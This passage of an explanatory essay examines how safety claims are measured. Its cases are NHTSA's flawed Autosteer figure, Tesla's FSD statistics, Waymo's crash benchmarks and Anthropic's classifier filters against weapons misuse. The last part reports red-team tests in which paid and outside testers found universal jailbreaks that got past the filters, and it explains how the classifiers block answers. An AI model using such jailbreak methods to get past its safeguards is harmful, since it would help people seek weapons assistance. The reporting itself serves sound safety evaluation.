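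A regulator that used a single figure for both rewards and safety decisions would get one of them wrong. If it rewarded the whole reduction of 600 at each company, it would pay the first developer for a reduction that would have happened anyway. If it deducted free-ridership when judging safety, it would treat the first chatbot as though it still caused 1,000 incidents, and might ban it or demand a second filter that it doesn't need. The reward should depend on the net reduction, and the decision about whether the chatbot is safe enough to sell should depend on the 400 incidents that remain.

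PJM's forecast includes the electricity that efficient refrigerators save, whoever caused people to buy them, because the grid needs less capacity either way. But PJM no longer pays anyone for those savings at auction.

A developer's reason for adopting a safeguard can still affect how long the protection lasts. The first developer may remove its filter when the customer contracts expire, and the second when the reward ends. A regulator could reasonably reward even a free rider for a binding promise to keep a filter it would otherwise have dropped, but the credit should then cover only the additional years.

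## Tesla's Autosteer and the 40 percent claim

American Efficient's critics mainly doubted that the company had caused the savings it sold. With Autosteer, a Tesla feature that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, it isn't clear that the crash rate fell at all. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after the cars received Autosteer. Two years later an outside analyst showed that the agency had left out many of the miles the cars had driven before receiving it.

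The figure came from an investigation into a possible defect. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which combined Autosteer with a cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. Autopilot required the driver to watch the road at all times. NHTSA (2017) found no defect and closed the case. It also compared how often airbags deployed in 43,781 Teslas before and after they received Autosteer. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 deployments per million miles. According to a footnote, these rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on.

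Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the finding the same day, as Fortune (2017) reported. In March 2018, after another driver died while using Autopilot, Tesla said the US government had found that the system reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent.

NHTSA contradicted this in May 2018. According to Insurance Journal, the agency said that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" and had not checked whether Autosteer was engaged. It had made a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often. A rough comparison may be good enough for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is a poor basis for crediting a company with a 40 percent reduction.

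### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traces the error to the mileage data. To separate the miles each car drove before and after Autosteer was installed, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. The mileage at installation was known only if the two readings matched, and for most cars they differed or at least one was missing.

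| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag deployments counted as "before" | Miles counted as "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 |

NHTSA apparently assumed that the cars in the last row had Autosteer from the day they were sold. (Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the result.) In the last two rows, the agency counted 18 deployments but no miles from before Autosteer. In the second row, it ignored the roughly 59 million miles between the two readings, 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted for those cars.

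Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before an update and 10,000 miles after it, with 10 crashes in each period. The true rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods. If the "before" mileage is missing for 400 of the cars but the analyst still counts all 10 crashes, the "before" rate becomes 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million, and the update seems to have cut crashes by 40 percent.

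NHTSA's totals were 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. Leaving out the 18 deployments that have no recorded miles lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 per million miles. If the missing 59 million miles are also split evenly between the two periods, the rate is about 0.72 both before and after, and the reduction disappears. The even split is only a guess, and the rate could have fallen or risen depending on how the miles were divided.

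### Why the reanalysis doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage for both periods. Their deployment rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, but this is also weak evidence about Autosteer.

The increase is based on only 32 airbag deployments before Autosteer was installed and 64 after. Accounting only for chance, the 95 percent range for the increase is roughly 4 to 140 percent. These cars are also only 13 percent of the total, and nobody knows why their records were complete when others were not.

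The comparison may also leave out some of the worst early crashes. A car wrecked before Tesla offered the update could never receive it, so it would not be in the data, while a car wrecked afterwards would be. This would make the "before" rate look too low. Some of the early miles also came before Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and other safety features, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggests that NHTSA could have used Teslas of the same age that never received Autopilot as a control group.

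The data themselves may be wrong. In the company's statistical model, cars that drove further were less likely to have a crash, the opposite of what one would expect. Repairs might explain this, since a damaged car spends time off the road, but Quality Control Systems Corp. says it cannot judge whether the data are trustworthy.

Tesla replied that the analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by then, according to Claims Journal. That is a fair reason not to apply either the 59 percent figure or the 40 percent figure to later versions of Autopilot, since both came from the same early cars. NHTSA said it was reviewing the report. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the 40 percent figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation by an overworked agency.

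Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on Tesla's mileage records. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, according to Quality Control Systems Corp. The institute found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. A modest benefit is possible, but this study doesn't support a 40 percent drop in serious crashes.

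### Drivers who stop watching the road

A system that steers well can still cause crashes if it leads drivers to pay less attention, a form of rebound. NHTSA's 2017 report cited a General Motors study in which drivers seemed to look away from the road for long periods slightly more often when the automatic steering was perfect than when it was imperfect. The agency nevertheless concluded that Tesla had dealt adequately with the risk of misuse.

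NHTSA reached a different conclusion after a second, much larger investigation. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In more than half, it was at least five seconds. In a set of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

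NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot to strengthen the controls. The investigation didn't measure Autopilot's net effect on safety, because it covered crashes that happened, not those Autopilot may have prevented. But it shows that a regulator can find a serious weakness in a safeguard without estimating a percentage.

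NHTSA also found that Tesla didn't know about every Autopilot crash, because the cars had never reported some of them. Cars report crashes over the mobile network, so a report may not reach Tesla if there is no signal or the antenna is damaged. Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

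### Ten times safer than what?

Tesla now makes larger claims about a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can handle junctions and city streets as well as highways but still needs a driver to supervise it. In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Company leaders have called FSD ten times safer than a human driver. By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla.

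In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), makes four main objections:

- Tesla counts its own crashes only if airbags deployed, but compares them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are less severe.
- The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.
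- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- Tesla may miss severe crashes that destroy the equipment the car uses to report them.

Correcting for the first objection alone reduces "ten times safer" to about three times. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got this figure by comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). His comparison is still between Teslas that average 4.1 years old and a national fleet that averages 12.8 years.

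Under the five-second rule, if a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which lowers the crash rate for FSD and raises it for manual driving. With a longer window, Tesla would count such crashes under FSD, but also some that FSD had nothing to do with.

Tesla has better evidence than its headline claim. *Article 39*, a set of studies Tesla prepared for European regulators, compares FSD with people driving other Teslas on the same type of road. The table gives major collisions (those in which airbags or similar devices deployed) per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

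| Type of road | Older Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | FSD | FSD compared with the newer Teslas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 50% lower |
| Local | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% lower |

Teslas using FSD had 382 major collisions in this period. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, at their collision rates, would have had about 750 over the same miles on the same types of road, so the reduction is 49 percent. The older Teslas, at theirs, would have had about 1,850, so the reduction is 79 percent. The two figures differ only because they use different baselines.

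The type of road also matters, because highways have the fewest collisions per mile and drivers used FSD on them more than they drove on them manually. Without adjusting for this, the reduction compared with the newer Teslas would appear to be 61 percent instead of 49.

Even the 49 percent may not be an effect of FSD. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may avoid it in heavy rain or confusing traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for weather, time of day or traffic, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. Tesla could get a causal estimate through random encouragement, as in the Michigan insulation study, for example by offering free access to FSD to randomly chosen owners. If it then compared all crashes among owners with and without the offer, it wouldn't need to know whether FSD or the person was driving in the last five seconds, and it would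 also count any crashes that happened because people had become less attentive when driving themselves.

The European figures are less certain because they rest on far fewer crashes. Tesla says cars using FSD were 4.1 times less likely to be in a collision there, but Webull, citing Reuters, reports only 12 collisions with the system on. With so few, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 2 to 8. EVwire gives an earlier figure, from July, of 5.2.

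Tesla also cites its own studies to dispute that FSD makes drivers less attentive. On highways, its monitoring system recorded a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on. But what counts as fatigue depends on Tesla's own software, and the study of where drivers looked when changing lanes used Tesla's engineering vehicles in Europe, not customers' cars. In September 2026, another member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on drivers who misuse the systems by sleeping (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

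Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the senators' letter, and NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA may not have the data to answer the senators. It requires companies to report certain crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate from those reports.

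### Who could check the figure

When NHTSA published the 40 percent figure, it did not give the number of airbag deployments or the number of miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. requested the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. The agency then refused the request, saying that disclosure could cause Tesla substantial competitive harm. After the court ruled against the agency's position, the government released the records in November 2018, 641 days after the request, and Tesla had been free to cite the figure throughout that time.

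The error was visible only in the records for individual cars, some of which showed crashes but no miles. Publishing the totals would not have revealed it, because 86 deployments divided by 64.8 million miles is 1.3 per million miles, as NHTSA said.

Access to Tesla's data is still uneven. Tesla now publishes miles and collision counts for FSD, so others can recalculate its rates, and it has removed confidentiality claims from its older robotaxi crash reports, according to Electrek. But the senators say it still redacts details of crashes involving FSD. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, has kept its reasoning secret at Tesla's request, according to TNW's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), a spokesperson for the European Transport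 Safety Council, a watchdog group, said Tesla should give its data to a university for independent verification.

A chatbot developer could make NHTSA's mistake. Suppose it keeps every complaint about harmful answers but deletes ordinary conversations after a few months. If it later compares complaints per million conversations before and after adding a filter, many of the earlier conversations will be missing, so the earlier complaint rate will be too high and the filter will look better than it is. A regulator could have an independent analyst examine the underlying records before endorsing a percentage. The analyst could sign a confidentiality agreement, which would protect trade secrets without making the public wait two years for a check.

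## Waymo's comparison with human drivers

NHTSA's figure for Autosteer was unreliable because many of the miles the cars had driven were missing. Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82 percent.

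| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not any error in the estimate for human drivers.

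Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, probably because even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo estimated a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at junctions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

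### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human benchmark is an adjusted baseline, much like the one for an office after a hot summer, but it is based on other drivers rather than the same cars at an earlier date. Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Taxi passengers mostly travel in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. For a taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the right human benchmark is 5. If the fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles, the reduction is 50 percent against a benchmark of 3 and 70 percent against a benchmark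 of 5. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that this adjustment raised its benchmarks by 18 to 29 percent in 2024.

The next problem is deciding what counts as a crash. Federal rules long required Waymo to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, while most data on human drivers come from police reports. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that both sources record fairly reliably, such as those in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed.

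People don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo counts every 68 recorded human injury crashes as 100. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

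Waymo's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human data it is compared with must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, or one per 100 miles. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, but only 1.9 crashes.

Waymo can't yet adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark will be too low if Waymo's taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then.

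### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo chose these methods itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They read the companies' accounts of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and they discussed any case without a majority. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the incidents.

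The result depends heavily on removing minor incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so if every incident counted, Waymo's rate would be over 80 percent higher. The researchers removed the minor incidents, which left 64, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75. They were unsure about 39 of the 64, and counting only the other 25 would raise the reduction to 88 percent.

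Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative, partly because many of the crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But police were involved in 16 percent of the incidents they excluded. Across all companies, about 180 incidents had some police involvement, compared with the 159 they counted. If Waymo's total should be higher by the same proportion, the reduction is about 64 percent instead of 68.

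For injury crashes alone, the study found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. That estimate rests on only 14 Waymo crashes, and it falls to about 75 percent when crashes of unknown severity are included for both Waymo and human drivers.

Part of this reduction comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly severe crashes of driverless vehicles with human ones. Someone was hurt in 66 percent of the human crashes and 28 percent of the driverless ones. When the driverless vehicle had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent. This is a good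 defense of the overall result, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from better driving.

Jang's study doesn't require mileage data because it looks only at the types of crashes that occur. In rear-end crashes, human drivers are as likely to hit the car in front as to be hit from behind. Automated vehicles hit the car in front only about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind. This ratio doesn't measure how often automated vehicles crash, but it is consistent with the Institute's finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, a figure based on just two crashes.

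The Institute's work has some ties to Waymo's. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, and two of the three authors had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies.

### National, local and newer-car baselines

The table compares the Institute's rate for Waymo, 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, with different human baselines. The rates cover slightly different years, so the comparison is rough.

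| Human baseline | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, all roads | 3.3 | 61% |
| The Institute's urban areas, without freeways | 4.06 | 68% |
| Waymo's local benchmark, without freeways | 4.72 | 73% |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 5.77 | 78% |

The national rate includes quiet rural roads and freeways where Waymo's taxis did little or no driving, so it is the least suitable of the four. Mistakenly using the national rate of 1.9 crashes, instead of 3.3 crashed vehicles, would give a reduction of only 33 percent.

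Human drivers in newer cars are a harder standard because those cars have better safety equipment. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

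Changing the baseline matters less here than it did for Tesla, where it changed the result from 79 percent to 49 percent. One reason is that the newer cars in the claims study were only moderately safer than the average car. Another is that Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is so large that the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for all of it.

All these baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Such people do drive, so the baselines are right for estimating how many crashes Waymo's taxis prevented, but they are less useful for deciding how safe a taxi ought to be. Waymo has compared its system with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

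### Why San Francisco looks different

In the Institute's study, Waymo's advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. This difference between cities nearly disappears for injury crashes. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three.

| City | Institute, all police-reportable crashes | Institute, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
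|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 76% | 90% |

(Austin had two Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 1.9, which is too few to mean much.)

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Phoenix, with 31 Waymo crashes, and San Francisco, with 25. Police records explain some of it. Human drivers in the San Francisco area had about 1.1 recorded crashes without a known injury per million miles, compared with 2.3 in Los Angeles and 3.3 in Phoenix. San Franciscans may actually have fewer minor crashes, but Waymo says that California police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests that uneven reporting may lie behind the 35 percent. Arizona also asks drivers to report damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000.

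Under-reporting across California could explain why San Francisco differs from Los Angeles only if it is worse in San Francisco. The Los Angeles figure is also uncertain because it comes from only six crashes.

Geography probably matters more, because the Institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the Institute's 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its benchmark to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the Institute's. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks almost match without that correction.

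San Francisco accounts for about 498 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, so the total depends heavily on the benchmark for that city. With the Institute's regional rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82 percent to 71 percent, while the number of crashes avoided would fall by almost half, to about 440. The regional rate is almost certainly too low for a dense city centre, so the true figures are probably closer to Waymo's. But the count is much more sensitive to the benchmark than the percentage is, so a regulator paying for each crash avoided would need to examine the San Francisco benchmark closely.

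### Problems with federal crash reports

NHTSA's crash-reporting rules, in force since 2021, don't require companies to report mileage, but Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate comparable crash rates for two other robotaxi companies, Zoox and Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023. They found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles.

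The reports were also hard to use. Companies often filed several for the same crash, and removing the duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies also redacted parts of nearly every written account and all of some. The form doesn't distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only advises it, and its injury categories don't match those the police use.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, adopt the police injury scale and publish data that researchers can use immediately. Reading every account by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

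Relying on the companies' own accounts also leads to errors. Jang used an AI model to assess from these accounts whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. The model classified 18 percent of crashes with a deployed airbag as not serious enough, and none of the accounts of those crashes mentioned the airbag. The Institute's researchers avoided this error by checking a separate field for airbags. The model also identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, judging by the points of contact, the automated vehicle had hit the other one.

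Since NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025, companies no longer have to report most injury-free crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, which brings the threshold closer to the one for human drivers. But they still have to report such a crash if it involved only one vehicle or if the automated vehicle hit something. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing minor crashes with a human benchmark.

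### Fatal crashes, freeways and blocked roads

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. Human drivers in the Institute's study had one for about every 45 million miles, so over Waymo's 50 million miles they would have had 1.1. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six. Two fatal crashes over that distance would look like a reduction of two-thirds, but human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a separate figure for deaths.

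The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is more certain but is still based on only three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and lists a case as unknown until it gets one. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 91 percent. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance.

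The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. In the Institute's data, freeways accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The figures don't measure how the cars would perform on other kinds of road or in snow, since none of the five cities gets much of it.

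Some harms never appear in crash data. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a reposted Verge article (2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. If a Waymo taxi stopped suddenly and made two other drivers collide, for example, the crash would not count against Waymo. Police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched, so the comparison is consistent.

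### Replacing car trips or adding new ones

In September 2026 Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person in each crash avoided. The estimate treats every Waymo mile as one that somebody would otherwise have driven. But some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and the taxis also drive empty between rides.

If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes over those miles. Waymo's cars had 183 over all their miles, so the number avoided falls from 841 to about 329, while the reduction per mile stays at 82 percent. The same problem arose with the chatbot that gained users because of its filter.

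Waymo argues that its taxis could increase total crashes only if they raised total traffic by more than 80 percent, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is wrong because a Waymo mile has about 18 percent of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile. Crashes would therefore increase if fewer than 18 percent of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, however small the effect on total traffic. A share that low seems unlikely for a taxi service, but nobody has measured it for these 271 million miles. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

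### Why outsiders could check the claim

The Institute could test Waymo's claim because it had the mileage and a list of crashes that the company was legally required to report. Waymo also publishes files that identify each crash and show how far its cars drove in each small area. Two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, examined the data in 2024, and Waymo credits them with prompting some changes in its next release. In that release, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to the total.

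The comparison is also easier because crashes are frequent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes allow a statistical conclusion after far fewer miles than severe ones. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes at Waymo's current benchmark, enough to detect a large reduction, but only 0.2 fatal crashes at the Institute's rate.

Finally, millions of people drive on the same streets, which provides a baseline that doesn't depend on Waymo. Such a comparison can also produce an unfavorable result for a company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

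A chatbot developer may lack several of these advantages. It knows how many conversations took place, but victims of misuse may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and the worst harms are much rarer than car crashes. There may also be no baseline from people doing the same job without the chatbot.

Waymo's 82 percent figure also reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the software, the remote staff who advise the cars, the company's choice of roads and the cars' adherence to the speed limit. Like a reading from a whole-building energy meter, it can't show how much any one part contributed. To claim credit for a single filter, an AI developer would need to compare the same system with and without it.

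The 82 percent figure combines results from every version of the software that has driven without a human driver since 2020, although recent versions account for most of the miles. Waymo uses tests and a written safety argument, both completed before release, to decide whether a new version is safe enough, rather than this figure. Like a verified energy saving, the figure covers only the past.

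## Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse

Attacks with chemical or biological weapons are too rare for any AI developer to demonstrate a reduction by counting them, as Waymo can with road crashes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead tests how often its filters stop people from getting help with such weapons. According to its February 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, new filters cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

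That is a 95 percent fall in successful prompts, but the risk of an attack may not have fallen by the same percentage. An attacker needs many useful answers and then has to turn them into a working weapon, and a few people could do this without Claude. Attackers also learn from their failures, so a filter may work less well next month than it did in the test.

### How the filters work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users sometimes find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second layer of protection that uses separate AI models called classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it. After each word or part of a word that Claude writes, an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system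 cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list permits a recipe for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. An AI model then generated many training prompts and answers on both kinds of topic, in different languages and styles.

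*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that runs a low-compute check on every conversation and examines only the suspicious ones closely. The first check uses signals from inside Claude. About 5.5 percent of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

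The 4.4 percent figure comes from a second test, in which Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated prompts against an improved version of the filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the improved filters refused an extra 0.38 percent, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

The starting figure of 86 percent depends on how Anthropic chose the prompts. The researchers had discarded those that failed even against a model with no safety training. When they instead sampled prompts that human testers had written, the prototype filters cut the success rate from 14 percent to 0.5 percent. The proportional reductions are almost the same, at 95 and 96 percent. But for every 100 prompts tried, the filters prevented about 82 successes in the first test and only 13 or 14 in the second.

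The result also depends on how detailed an answer must be to count as a success. When half the detail of an unprotected model's answers was enough, nine of the human testers' reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the full detail was required, no report contained more than five.

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The test had eight levels, each with its own forbidden question, and nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A regulator checking the results on the fifth day would have recorded no complete failures in thousands of hours of testing.

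### Results from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested four generations of filters by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack method as high-risk if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Filter system | Prompts from testers | High-risk methods found | Rate per million prompts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
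| One filter reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter using Claude's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system needs much less extra computing than the first, and Anthropic estimates the increase at about 1 percent. The evidence that it is also harder to defeat is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk methods, and there would be about a 12 percent chance of getting one or none. The comparison is also weaker because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

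Prompts are a poor denominator too. A mile driven by a Waymo taxi is roughly comparable to any other mile on the same streets, but a tester can send one carefully designed prompt or a thousand hopeless ones. If testers sent twice as many hopeless prompts, the rate in the table would halve without any change in the filter. The time testers needed may be more informative. They took 30 hours to find the one high-risk method against the newest system and spent about 1,736 hours in total.

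Paid testers may not find everything that determined experts would. Specialists outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The 0.05 percent of conversations that the filter refuses probably come mostly from people who work in biology and chemistry. If 1 in 200 conversations were about such work and all the refusals were among them, the filter would refuse 10 percent of those conversations. Harmful and ordinary research can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. The company has since retrained the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, to block fewer harmless requests.

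### Why the tested rate doesn't last

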